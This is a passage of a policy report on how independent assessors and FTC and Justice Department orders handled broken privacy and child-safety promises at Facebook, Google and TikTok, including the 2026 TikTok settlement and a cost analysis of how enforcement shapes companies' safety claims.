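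The strongest objection from the other direction concerns privacy. *Meta's settlement* requires age checks for everyone in the participating states, and EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that this includes adults. It also objects to how much parents will learn about their teenagers' online lives. Supervising parents will see the usernames of people who message their child, which could matter a great deal to a gay teenager with hostile parents. The agreement limits how long Meta may keep data collected only to check ages, which reduces the risk to adults but not the risk to that teenager.

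### Compliance by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is little evidence for judging Meta's compliance. The deadlines for the first payments and for choosing an auditor have passed, but most of the changes to the apps are not yet due. Meta has until late December to introduce the interruptions and the chronological feed, and until late February 2027 to introduce the daily limit, the night block and the new methods for finding users under 13. The auditor's first public summary will probably not appear before the end of 2027.

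## Whether outside assessors catch broken promises

Meta's settlement with the states provides for an auditor, and outsiders have checked the company's promises before. New York got Facebook to accept an examiner in 2007, and the FTC has required regular outside assessments of its privacy program since 2012. Most of this history concerns privacy rather than child safety, but it gives some idea of whether an outsider paid by the company finds a broken promise before a journalist or regulator does.

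### New York's examiner

In 2007, investigators for New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, posed as worried parents of underage users and complained to Facebook. The company answered slowly or not at all, according to The Register (2007). Cuomo considered Facebook's public claims about protecting minors deceptive. Facebook settled that October without admitting wrongdoing, and NZ Herald reported that it paid no penalty.

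Proskauer's *New York Attorney General Settlement with Facebook Creates New Model* (2007) lists the terms. Facebook promised to start dealing with complaints about nudity, pornography, harassment or unwelcome contact within 24 hours. For complaints emailed to a particular address, it would also report back within 72 hours on what it had done. An Independent Safety and Security Examiner, whom Cuomo's office had to approve, would report on the company's performance every six months for two years. Parents and users could send the examiner feedback through a link on the site.

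The design was good in some ways. The agreement set the standard in hours, so Facebook could not choose an easier one, and the feedback link gave the examiner evidence from outside the company. Anyone could also repeat the original test by sending a complaint and waiting. Facebook welcomed the examiner in its *New York Attorney General Cuomo Agreement* (2007). It also said there that it cared deeply about its users, but no examiner could check that claim.

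Like the response target in Meta's later settlement, though, the standard covered how quickly answers came, not whether they were right. The examiner could recommend further measures only on complaint handling, and the reports went to Cuomo's office. The terms Proskauer lists include no duty to publish them. Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, thought the agreement was too weak and wanted age verification and children's profiles hidden from adults.

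New Mexico's investigators found Facebook's handling of complaints inadequate again in 2023. The examiner's term had ended about fourteen years earlier, so this is not evidence against the examiner. It does suggest that two years of checking is short for a promise that parents will keep relying on.

### How an FTC assessment works

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about how much of their information outside apps could access. The resulting order, which became final in 2012, required a "comprehensive privacy program" and an outside assessment every two years for twenty years. Google accepted a similar order in 2011. FTC officials said auditors would make sure the companies kept the commitments in their privacy policies, and one predicted an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

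Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, reviewed the public versions of the reports and found a much weaker check. The company chooses the assessor and pays it under a contract the public cannot see. Facebook and Google both chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

The company also writes the standard, which consists of "management assertions" about its program and "controls", the policies and procedures that are supposed to make the assertions true. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described nine assertions and 61 controls. Google made seven assertions, including that it had a written privacy program and that particular employees worked on it.

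The assessor then looks for evidence that the controls exist and operate. Accountants call this testing, but Gray points out that a test can consist of asking employees whether an assertion is true, or confirming that the company has posted a privacy policy. Accounting standards require only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion, and written policies are often enough in practice, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019).

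Finally, an outside assessment can catch a broken promise only if someone reads it. Facebook had to send the FTC its first assessment, but later ones only if the agency asked. The public saw only heavily redacted versions. The public version of Google's first report was only 22 pages long, though the company offered search, email, YouTube and many other services.

Accountants call this kind of exercise an attestation, because the assessor gives an opinion on a statement by management. Gray quotes a security expert who compared it to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar. The terms are confusing because an attestation is technically a type of audit, while Hoofnagle (2016), a law professor at Berkeley, uses "assessment" for something less intense than an audit. The important difference is whether the outsider tests the safeguard or only the company's account of it. If a company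 requires employees to use strong passwords, for example, a weak assessment confirms that the rule exists, whereas a real audit includes an attempt to set up an account with a weak password.

The filter in the hypothetical messaging app would look good in an attestation, because the company could truthfully say that it has a written policy on contact between adults and children, that engineers review the filter every month and that new staff get training. An auditor who registered as a 14-year-old and messaged a child would find the problem in minutes, but one who used only honest birth dates would miss it, because the filter works as designed when people give their real age. The test has to start from the company's claim to parents that the filter blocks strangers.

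Gray found no sign that assessors under the FTC's orders had listed the companies' public promises about privacy, apart from the official policy, or checked whether the companies kept them. If they did not, a company could pass its assessment even if an executive had made a false promise in an interview. Gray could read only redacted versions of the assessments, so some of this work may be hidden. Gray also thinks that a sufficiently detailed attestation would closely resemble an audit, so the report's label is less of a problem than what the company lists for assessment.

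### Three favorable opinions

PwC gave Facebook's privacy controls a favorable opinion in each of its first three assessments, the third of which covered February 2015 to February 2017. In April 2018 it became clear that the personal information of as many as 87 million users had gone improperly to Cambridge Analytica. Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) reported that it was unclear from the public version of the assessment whether Facebook had told PwC about this. More than half of that version's 54 pages were fully blacked out.

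Either Facebook's management withheld the most important fact from PwC, which relied on management for information, or PwC knew and still decided that the controls deserved a favorable opinion. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken the order within months of its becoming final, well before the third assessment.

PwC's first assessment of Facebook, which the FTC received in 2013, did give one useful warning. Facebook let phone makers retrieve users' data, in some cases including data from friends who believed they had blocked such sharing. PwC examined the arrangements with Microsoft and the BlackBerry maker Research in Motion. It found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether the two companies followed its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018).

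Facebook then changed the control to require phone makers to agree to its data policy, and PwC reported no exceptions when it tested this in the next two assessments. The public learned about the original finding in 2018, from a letter Facebook had sent to Senator Ron Wyden. Facebook maintains that the order allowed the sharing because the phone makers were "service providers", which is open to dispute. The episode suggests that better testing is not enough by itself. The assessor found a weakness at the first attempt, but Facebook responded with a less demanding control, and the FTC did not stop the sharing even though it had the warning in its files.

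FTC staff did read some of the reports critically. In June 2015 they asked how far PwC had examined the companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", on the understanding that Facebook would forward it to the FTC. PwC confirmed that it had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, though it had tested Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them. Facebook argued that the order covered only the practices of Facebook, Inc.

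Staff asked about acquisitions again in 2017. By then Facebook had introduced a control specifically for acquisitions, so the first letter may have helped. The correspondence became public because EPIC (2018), a privacy group, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act.

Google's first assessment went much the same way. PwC reported in 2012 that Google had a comprehensive privacy program. The assessment covered a period when Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, but Gray found no mention of this in the public version. The Wall Street Journal exposed the practice, and the FTC acted on the Journal's reporting.

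Hoofnagle studied Google's report and one on TRENDnet, a seller of internet-connected cameras, and concluded that FTC assessments were not enough to make companies keep their promises. According to his abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, policymakers wrongly thought the assessments were as rigorous as formal audits, which let the FTC and the companies present them as effective. David Vladeck, who had promoted the assessments as head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told MLex in 2019 that with hindsight the agency would probably write the orders differently.

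This sample is small and probably biased. A failed assessment becomes well known when a newspaper finds what the assessor missed. If an assessor persuades a company to repair a safeguard before anyone is hurt, the only trace may be a paragraph that the FTC blacks out. Assessors may well have had such successes at Facebook and Google. Even so, the assessors' favorable opinions contained no warning of the two best-known failures, when users most needed one.

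### A stricter order for Facebook

The FTC's next order, *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), still lets Facebook select the assessor, but a committee of independent directors and an FTC official must now both approve the choice. Facebook cannot remove the assessor without approval from a majority of that committee. The committee meets the assessor every quarter, partly without management present.

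The assessor must look for gaps, cite specific evidence for each finding and explain why that evidence is sufficient. No finding may rest primarily on management's assertions. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor and normally has ten days to send a finished report to the FTC. If the FTC asks for the assessor's documents, the assessor may not withhold them as confidential or privileged, although Facebook can keep privileged material from the assessor.

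Another clause addresses the question PwC's third report left open. It requires Facebook to notify both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside company has obtained or used the data of 500 or more users in breach of Facebook's terms. Facebook would now violate the order if it confirmed another incident like Cambridge Analytica and left its assessor to learn about it from the news.

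The order took effect in April 2020, and Facebook hired a consulting firm, Protiviti. Protiviti's first report, in mid-2021, was 230 pages long. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) quotes Protiviti's view that the new program was "logical and appropriately comprehensive" but had gaps and weaknesses that would require substantial further work and investment. Protiviti also tested whether outside apps could do more than Facebook's terms allowed, which was the weakness behind the Cambridge Analytica affair.

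Facebook got three favorable opinions under the loose rules and a critical report under the strict ones. The new rules probably explain part of the difference, but Facebook had also changed assessors, and the new one, Protiviti, was reviewing a program in its first months, when gaps were to be expected.

In May 2023 the FTC cited Protiviti's findings when it proposed to tighten the order. This is the clearest case of an assessment of Facebook contributing to enforcement. Appel (2023) reported that the alleged violations came to light after the assessment, which could give the impression that Protiviti had uncovered them. The dates make that doubtful. The FTC alleged two false promises:

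- Facebook had said in 2018 that apps would lose access to the data of users who had not opened them for 90 days, but some kept it until mid-2020.
- Facebook had told parents that children on its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts the parents approved, but between late 2017 and mid-2019 some children could reach unapproved people in group chats and video calls.

Protiviti's first report covered the six months to April 2021, after both problems had ended. The firm found weaknesses in the program meant to prevent such problems. That is useful, because a better program presumably leads to fewer broken promises. But the Messenger Kids promise was a plain claim about a named feature, so someone with a few test accounts could have checked it by starting a group call.

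Meta called the FTC's move baseless and said it had spent "vast resources" on an industry-leading privacy program, according to Insurance Journal (2023). It also argued in court that a federal court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. In April 2026, the government was still opposing Meta's attempt to stop the proceeding, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). By then, nearly five years after Protiviti's first report, the FTC had not been able to tighten the order.

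The public has learned little from the stricter assessments. Swift's outlet requested Protiviti's report in August 2021 and received it in parts, without the full explanation of the gaps. Meta said that the FTC had decided on the redactions, with input from Meta and Protiviti, to protect confidential commercial information. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a security weakness could help an attacker. But the agency also blacked out the number of documents that Protiviti had reviewed, and it is less clear whom that protected.

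### Regulators that kept more control

Some other arrangements left less up to the company. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commissioner conducted its own review of Facebook in 2011 and 2012, published its conclusions in two audit reports and required 45 specific changes. Facebook told the FTC that the review had given its privacy work a substantial boost. Facebook's praise is weak evidence that the review helped, and the changes did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica affair, but a regulator can check specific changes one at a time on a second visit.

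The FTC acted on gaps in the assessments of Upromise, which offered consumers a browser toolbar that collected their data. In 2017 it alleged that the company had broken an earlier order, partly by submitting assessments that were too narrow. Under the new order, Upromise needed the FTC's approval for the assessment's scope and design as well as for the assessor. It also had to get an independent specialist in website design to certify that its disclosures were clear and prominent. That certification bears much more directly on whether consumers were deceived than a review of internal policies does.

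The order against Herbalife, a multi-level marketing company, went further. The FTC must approve the compliance auditor's work plan and budget in advance, and it can dismiss the auditor. Herbalife must also investigate complaints about its compliance and tell each complainant the result. Gray offers these orders as models, and they look like good ones, but their terms are not evidence that an auditor later caught anything.

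### What a useful audit needs

| | New York agreement, 2007 | FTC order, 2012 | FTC order, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of outsider | Attorney general's office had to approve | Facebook, with government approval | Facebook, with approval from independent directors and the FTC |
| Standard | Response times in the agreement | Facebook's own assertions and controls | Duties in the order, which Facebook turns into safeguards |
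| Main evidence | Complaint handling and users' feedback | Checks on the controls Facebook listed | The assessor's own review |
| Report to the enforcer | Every six months | First report, then on request | Every report |
| Public version | Not among the listed terms | Heavily redacted | Heavily redacted |

The failures at Facebook and Google had several causes, and a fix for one would have left the others in place. An audit of a safety promise seems to need at least five things:

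- Independence. The enforcer should approve the auditor and the plan of work, and the company should not be able to dismiss the auditor alone. PwC's habit of answering the FTC through its client shows why approval of the firm's name is not enough.
- Access. The auditor needs internal records and must hear about known failures. Otherwise a company can obtain a favorable opinion by keeping quiet.
- Its own tests. The auditor should try to defeat the safeguard, and should take the standard from what the company told the public. The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states has good access, but the ban on misleading statements is outside the audit.
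- A published result. Parents need to know which promises the auditor tested and which ones failed, even if the technical details stay confidential.
- A route to the enforcer. The report should go straight to someone who can act on it, with a deadline for the company to fix what the auditor found. PwC's warning about phone makers reached the FTC and changed little.

The third condition is the most important for claims-based enforcement, because an independent auditor with full access can still spend two years confirming only that staff attended training. The fifth is probably the hardest to meet. An order can require that a report reach a regulator within ten days, but the regulator may lack the staff to pursue it or may spend years in court.

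Payment also makes it difficult for assessors to be independent. Gray suggests that the FTC should hire and direct assessors while the company pays. Federal law restricts agencies from taking money that Congress has not given them, but Gray argues that this restriction would not apply if the payment were part of the remedy for a violation. The FTC's 2023 proposal for Meta would have barred new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. Giving an assessor that power would also give the company a much stronger reason to want a lenient one.

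Companies have little reason to help an auditor find problems. Misuse of data often goes undetected, so a company that reports its own violation may be giving up a good chance of escaping any penalty. Gray proposes copying the federal sentencing guidelines, which reduce a company's fine if it had an effective compliance program and reported the offense promptly. The discount would have to be large, because confessing raises a company's chance of being penalized from p, in the earlier deterrence formula, to nearly one. If p is 0.25, confessing lowers the expected penalty only if the discount is more than three-quarters.

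A weak assessment can also do harm. In 2015 an FTC commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented from a case against the identity-protection company LifeLock, arguing that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. Gray wants the FTC to make clear that obtaining an assessment is not a defense. Otherwise, a company could choose the assessor, write the standard, pay for the opinion and then rely on it when a regulator accused the company of breaking its promises.

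## Companies that break their orders

The FTC can seek penalties from a company that breaks an order, even when it could not have fined the company for the original deception. Despite this added reason to be careful, TikTok, Facebook and Google each faced a second federal case over conduct that their first orders had allegedly forbidden.

### TikTok's first order

TikTok inherited its order from Musical.ly, a video-sharing app that launched in 2014. Users had to give personal and contact details to register. Until October 2016, a "my city" tab also let them find, follow and message other users within 50 miles. The app did not ask users their age until July 2017. According to PPC Land (2026), the government alleged that the operators knew many users were under 13 and had received thousands of complaints from parents whose children had signed up without their knowledge. ByteDance, a Chinese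 company, bought Musical.ly in December 2017 and merged it into TikTok the following August.

In February 2019 the operators agreed to pay $5.7 million, nearly twice the previous record for a COPPA case, and to take down every video made by a child under 13. The commissioners approved the settlement 5-0 (FTC, 2019), and a federal court entered the order that March.

ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million* describes the order as the two sides had proposed it. The proposed order permanently barred the operators from breaking the COPPA Rule. For ten years they had to keep records of their compliance and of consumers' complaints, and the government could demand documents or depositions on 14 days' notice. But they had to file only one sworn report, a year after the order, and then notices of certain corporate changes. The government has since described the order as requiring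 sworn reports for ten years. If the final order matched the proposed text, TikTok did not have to report regularly on its compliance after March 2020. The listed duties do not include an outside assessment of the kind Facebook and Google had to accept.

### The second case against TikTok

On 2 August 2024, the Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance, claiming that TikTok had knowingly let children open accounts and interact with adults since 2019 (CBS News, *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims*, 2026). TikTok's "Kids Mode" would have restricted the data it collected from children, but the government alleged that TikTok let children aged 12 and under bypass it (MediaPost, *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M*, 2026). TikTok also allegedly ignored parents who asked it to delete their children's accounts, and kept accounts it knew belonged to children under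 13 (Associated Press, *TikTok settles children's privacy suit with DOJ for $400 million*, 2026).

According to PPC Land's account of the case, children could once avoid TikTok's question about age by signing up with a Google or Facebook login. The government also alleged that TikTok's reviewers spent an average of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child.

Kids Mode protected only the children whom TikTok recognized as children, like the filter in the hypothetical messaging app. A regulator could have asked what TikTok had led parents to believe about Kids Mode. The Justice Department instead sued under COPPA, so it did not have to show that TikTok had misled anyone.

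The Justice Department announced a $400 million settlement on 21 August 2026, before the case reached trial. TikTok agreed to pay $300 million immediately and the other $100 million only if a court ended the 2019 order. TikTok admitted no wrongdoing, Curi reported, and the department noted that there had been "no determination of liability".

In September 2026, Texas state judge Cory Liu ruled that TikTok had misled consumers about its efforts to protect minors from inappropriate content, according to MLex's *TikTok violated state consumer protection law, Texas judge says* (2026). He granted the state partial summary judgment, which a judge can do when the important facts are not in real dispute. The federal government obtained a large payment but no such ruling.

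### Paying to end an order

The Justice Department accepted the $100 million condition and, on the day it announced the settlement, asked the court to end the order. The department makes three main arguments in its 28-page motion, which PPC Land describes in detail.

First, TikTok's US business must obey COPPA with or without the order, so the order only adds duties that Congress never imposed. Second, circumstances have changed. Since January 2026, an American-controlled joint venture has run the US business, with ByteDance keeping 19.9%. The department called the venture a successor to Musical.ly "thrice removed". TikTok had also improved its age checks, and the settlement provided a remedy. Third, the executive branch sets enforcement priorities, so a court should generally accept the government's decision to stop supervising a company.

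The first argument leaves out the main benefit of an order. If TikTok breaks COPPA while the order is in force, the government can ask the court to hold it in contempt. Without the order, the government would have to file a new lawsuit, and the last one took two years to settle. TikTok's records and the government's right to question its staff would also matter in any future case.

The change of ownership is a better argument, since the new owners did not choose what Musical.ly did in 2014. But the law makes successors responsible for old orders so that companies cannot escape them by reorganizing. Investors in TikTok's competitors, who are suing over the deal, also dispute how much has changed. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they allege that TikTok's US business still has a deep "operational relationship" with ByteDance. They have a commercial interest in that claim, though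 they say a former TikTok employee can support it.

The evidence about age checks came from a TikTok employee's sworn declaration. In 2023 and 2024, TikTok asked all users without a birth date on file to provide one, and banned those who did not answer or gave an age under 13. It now scans captions, biographies and messages for signs that a user is too young, and sends suspicious accounts through two levels of human review. These measures sound useful, but the declaration gives no estimate of how many children still get through, a weakness it shares with the management assertions that PwC accepted at Facebook.

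Critics objected to both the size of the payment and the loss of supervision. Fairplay's *Statement on the DOJ's $400 million settlement with TikTok & ByteDance* (2026) calls the payment "a drop in the bucket" next to annual revenue of $33 billion. Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, also objected that the settlement gave TikTok no new duties, whereas Epic Games had to change Fortnite's default settings. This second objection seems stronger, because a payment to the Treasury does nothing for a child who lies about her age on TikTok.

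The plans for the money were also unusual. Sources told ABC News that the administration might spend it on President Trump's "beautification" projects in Washington, including a 250-foot arch (*TikTok, feds settle children's privacy lawsuit for $400 million*, 2026). The Justice Department did not immediately say where the money would go. A government that can spend a settlement on projects it wants has a reason to prefer a quick payment to years of supervision.

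*A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026) suggests the condition means either that the government negotiated an extra $100 million or that TikTok was willing to pay that much to be free of the order. On the second reading, an order can cost a company far more than its original penalty, since $100 million is about 17 times what Musical.ly paid. The order's ten-year duties had about two and a half years left, so TikTok would have been paying roughly $40 million a year to end them. This is a rough estimate because the ban on breaking COPPA has no end date and the parties never published what the $100 million was for.

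In a tentative ruling on 18 September, Judge George Wu wrote that without more detail he could not tell whether the government had secured a "durable remedy", according to Shepardson (2026), in *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*. At a hearing three days later, he said he would not end the order just because the Justice Department had asked him to, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. In Shepardson's account, Wu rejected only the request to end the order, though MediaPost described this as a rejection of the whole settlement. The order therefore stays in force, with its reporting and record-keeping duties running until 2029. The first $300 million of the settlement did not depend on that request, but the last $100 million is not due.

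Companies had tried to escape orders before. In 2023 X Corp., which had taken over Twitter, asked a court to end or change an order that Twitter had accepted the year before. It also wanted to stop the FTC from questioning its owner, Elon Musk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023). In TikTok's case, the government itself made the request, which left only the judge to defend the order.

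### Facebook's repeated cases

Facebook's 2012 order required the privacy program that PwC assessed and also forbade the company to misrepresent how it protected users' information. In July 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had done so anyway. According to Public Citizen's *United States v. Facebook*, the government accused the company of misleading users about their control over facial recognition and about how much of their data others could get. The government also alleged that Facebook had collected phone numbers to make accounts more secure and then used them to target advertisements.

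The charge about phone numbers is the clearest example of a broken promise. Users who gave Facebook a number to protect their accounts had no reason to expect advertisers to benefit from it, and one can see the problem without deciding what makes a privacy program "comprehensive." Facebook settled for $5 billion, more than 200 times what Google had paid for breaking its order, and accepted the stricter order described in the previous section.

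In 2023, the FTC charged Meta over Messenger Kids and apps' access to users' data. Most of the conduct is better evidence that the first order was weak than that the $5 billion penalty failed to deter Meta. The alleged problem with Messenger Kids had ended before the new order took effect, and the apps lost their access within months of it.

The 2023 proceeding has not produced a decision that settles these charges, although a child who was ten when the alleged flaw existed in 2018 would now be about 18. Meta was still arguing about jurisdiction before a federal judge in Washington in November 2026, Law360 reported. The argument appears to target the FTC's attempt to change the order. If it succeeds, it would block that change without anyone deciding whether parents were misled.

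The jury in New Mexico's privacy case came closer to a finding of repeated deception. Some of the statements it found deceptive were about Facebook's response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in 2018. By then, the 2012 order already banned false statements about privacy. The jury applied state law and did not decide whether Facebook had broken the order. But it did hear a contested case, while Facebook agreed to pay the $5 billion without one.

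Google's repeat case was quicker. The company paid a $22.5 million penalty in 2012 for bypassing Safari's privacy settings, about a year after its first order. A newspaper had exposed the practice, so the FTC did not have to discover it. Journalists cannot easily expose the failure of a safeguard that works only inside a company's own systems.

| Company | First order | Payment with that order | Alleged repeat | Time until the government acted | Result by December 2026 |
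|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2019 | $5.7 million | Children's accounts without parental consent | About 5 years | $300 million due at once and $100 million only if the order ends |
| Facebook | 2012 | None | Misleading users about control over their data | About 7 years | $5 billion and a stricter order |
| Google | 2011 | None | Bypassing Safari's privacy settings | About 1 year | $22.5 million |

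The 2023 charges against Meta are not in the table because they mostly concern conduct from before its second order.

### Measuring how often companies reoffend

Three famous cases don't establish how often companies break their orders. Calculating that rate would require counting all the companies under orders and finding out how many broke them. The FTC does not appear to publish such a count, or the share of companies it has pursued a second time.

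Even that share could be badly misleading. Suppose that 100 companies are under orders, 10 of them large and 90 small, and that a fifth of each group, two large companies and 18 small ones, break their orders. If the regulator watches the large companies more closely, it might catch both large offenders but only two of the 18 small ones. The public would then see a reoffending rate of 4%, when the true rate is 20%. Large companies would also appear nine times as likely to reoffend as small ones, although both groups broke their orders at the same rate.

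In general, the rate that the public sees is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection:

observed rate = true rate × chance of detection

An observed recidivism rate of 4% could mean that 4% of companies break their orders and the regulator catches them all, or that 20% do and the regulator catches a fifth of them. The observed rate depends on how much the regulator checks, and it would fall to zero if the regulator stopped checking.

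Violations per year under an order would be a fairer measure than violations per company, because a company that has been under an order for fifteen years has had more time to break it than one that signed last month. A company with dozens of products also has more chances to break a general ban on false statements than a company with one app.

The result also depends on what counts as a violation. If only a court's finding counts, neither TikTok's 2024 case nor Facebook's 2019 case qualifies, because both companies settled first. Counting allegations would include both cases, but it would also include accusations that a court later rejected. YouTube's 2019 settlement involved the same corporate group as Google's Safari case, but it concerned children's data under a different law. Whether it counts as a second repeat offense by Google depends on how similar the offenses have to be.

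Even the true rate at which companies break their orders would not show whether orders work. If 20% of companies under orders deceive their customers, but 30% of similar companies without orders do, the orders may be helping considerably. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that companies come under orders because regulators already suspect them of breaking the law.

The FTC could learn a lot by randomly choosing 50 of the companies under its orders and testing one important promise at each, using test accounts or software that records what an app sends. If 10 of the 50 failed, the failure rate among all companies under orders would probably be between about 10% and 34%. That range is wide, but it would be much better evidence than a list of companies that journalists happened to catch.

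The famous cases matter even if we don't know how often companies break their orders, because these companies serve so many people. More than 200 million Americans use TikTok. If only one company in a hundred broke its order, but nearly every teenager used its app, parents would still have reason to worry.

### Why orders fail

Small penalties may explain why companies break their orders. TikTok paid $5.7 million with its first order, and Facebook and Google paid nothing with theirs. But a company deciding whether to break an order should care more about the penalty for breaking it than the one that came with it. The law allows very large penalties for breaking an order, but companies actually pay less. Fairplay's *Statement on DOJ's Reported Settlement with TikTok* (2026) points out that $400 million would cover fewer than 8,000 violations at the legal maximum. If a million children had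 accounts they should not have had, TikTok would be paying $400 for each. Delay also helps the company. At the 10% return used earlier, paying $400 million in August 2026 cost TikTok only about half as much, in 2019 terms, as paying it at the time of the first order would have.

Facebook's $5 billion penalty is the best available test of whether a much larger penalty prevents further violations, but the evidence is thin. Protiviti found gaps in the privacy program, but these are not the same as broken promises, and the 2023 charges mostly concern conduct from before the penalty. Small penalties remain a plausible cause of the first round of violations, but there is little proof that large ones prevent more.

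Vague duties only partly explain why companies break their orders. Facebook could argue for years about what a reasonable privacy program includes, but its promise about Messenger Kids was plain. TikTok's order was equally plain, telling it to follow a rule that already required parental consent and deletion at a parent's request. The difficulty in TikTok's case was that COPPA applies to a general service only when it actually knows a user is under 13, so the service can reduce its duties by not finding out, for example by offering a login that skips the question about age. An AI developer whose duties depended on the risks it "knows" about would have a similar reason not to run the tests most likely to reveal them.

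Weak monitoring is a better-supported explanation. TikTok had no regular outside assessor, and the assessments of Facebook and Google had the failings already described. Poor monitoring weakens any penalty and lets a violation continue for longer. However, a regulator also has to act on what it learns, and some of the delay came after the FTC had been warned. Advocacy groups had urged it to investigate TikTok after the 2019 order, and it had PwC's warning about phone makers in its files for years.

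Whether a company that breaks its order stays under supervision depends partly on politics. In his first term, Trump tried to force ByteDance to sell TikTok. In his second, he repeatedly delayed enforcing a law that would have banned the app unless ByteDance sold it, and his administration then helped to arrange a sale of the US business (New York Times, 2026). The Biden administration sued TikTok over children's privacy, and the Trump administration settled the case and tried to end the order. This history helps to explain why TikTok nearly escaped supervision, though not why it allegedly broke the order from 2019 onward. A change of government does not always help the company. The FTC proposed tighter terms for Meta under President Biden, and the government was still defending that proceeding in April 2026.

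The remaining explanation is that products change faster than orders. Messenger Kids did not exist when Facebook accepted its 2012 order, and the order could cover it only because the ban on false statements about privacy was general. A narrower order might have been easier to enforce against the products of 2012 but useless against Messenger Kids. Musical.ly's order also remained in place after the app was gone, and then after the company that had absorbed it changed owners.

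The problem would be greater for an AI developer, which may replace its main model several times in one year of an order. An order that listed the exact tests for one model would soon be out of date, while one that required only "appropriate testing" would lead to the same arguments as Facebook's privacy program. A better order could require the developer to show, before each release, that every safeguard it advertises works on the new model, with an outside tester choosing how to check. The tests could then change with each model, and the developer could still change its products as often as it liked.

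## What enforcement does to the promises other companies make

An order binds only the company that receives it, but competitors can see what the case cost and change their own behavior. Regulators would like them to improve their safeguards, but promising less is often cheaper.

### The incentive to say less

Suppose the company behind the hypothetical messaging app sees a competitor pay a large penalty over a similar filter. Its own page for parents still has the false line "our filter blocks strangers from messaging children". As in the earlier example, the penalty is 400 and the company has a 0.25 chance of paying it. Fixing the filter would cost 50. If the company changed the line to "our filter helps to limit unwanted contact", it would lose 30 in business from parents who wanted a firmer promise. If it deleted the line, it would lose 45.

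| Response | Repairs | Lost business | Expected penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the false claim | 0 | 0 | 0.25 × 400 = 100 | 100 |
| Fix the filter and keep the claim | 50 | 0 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | 70 |
| Weaken the claim | 0 | 30 | 0.01 × 400 = 4 | 34 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The fixed filter still carries some risk because a regulator could read "blocks" strictly. The weaker claim carries almost none because it contains so little to disprove.

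The penalty deters the false claim by making it the most expensive choice, but the company will reword its page instead, because that costs about half as much as fixing the filter. A larger penalty does not help. At 2,000, fixing the filter and keeping the claim would cost 150, weakening the claim would cost 50, and deleting it would still cost 45. The company would then delete the claim, and a company whose filter had always worked well might do the same.

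But if parents cared so much about the promise that either change in wording would lose the company 100, the company would fix the filter. Enforcement should therefore improve the safeguards that customers ask about more than the ones they seldom think about, such as a developer's tests for severe risks. The cost of the safeguard matters too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, while editing a sentence in a safety framework costs almost nothing unless somebody notices.

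Parents learn more from a weaker claim that a filter "helps to limit" contact with strangers than from a claim that it blocks them, and the law of deception exists to prevent false beliefs, not to improve filters. Weakening the claim does harm when a company had been improving its filter to live up to the stronger one and then stops.

### How children's channels responded to the YouTube case

Some of the best measurements of how other businesses respond to an enforcement case involving children come from YouTube, although they cover videos rather than promises. Under its 2019 settlement, YouTube had to stop collecting personal information from people watching videos made for children. In January 2020, it turned off personalized advertising on those videos, along with comments, personalized recommendations and other features.

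In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 5,066 popular American channels and 1.8 million videos from July 2018 to December 2020. They measured how much the output of children's channels changed after the settlement took effect, and subtracted the change at channels that did not make children's videos. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, but not of anything that influenced them differently, as school closures in 2020 may have done.

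Children's channels released 18% fewer videos. Channels that had made videos for both children and other audiences released 16% fewer and cut the share made for children by more than a third. The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* also reports a fall in quality. The proportion of original content fell by 9%, creators wrote 28% fewer of their own captions, and views of children's channels fell by 20%. Johnson and colleagues report that a separate study of 1,676 educational channels found a similar drop in supply.

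The creators probably responded mainly to lost income. Some who had tried turning off personalized advertising saw their ad prices fall by 60% to 90%. But the FTC had also told creators that they could owe up to $42,530 for each children's video that they failed to label and that YouTube's software also missed. The study cannot separate these two pressures, and it did not measure whether anyone made fewer safety claims. It does show that many businesses will move away from a category that has become expensive if they have a choice. Safety promises can become expensive in the same way, and a company can drop a promise more easily than a channel can change its subject.

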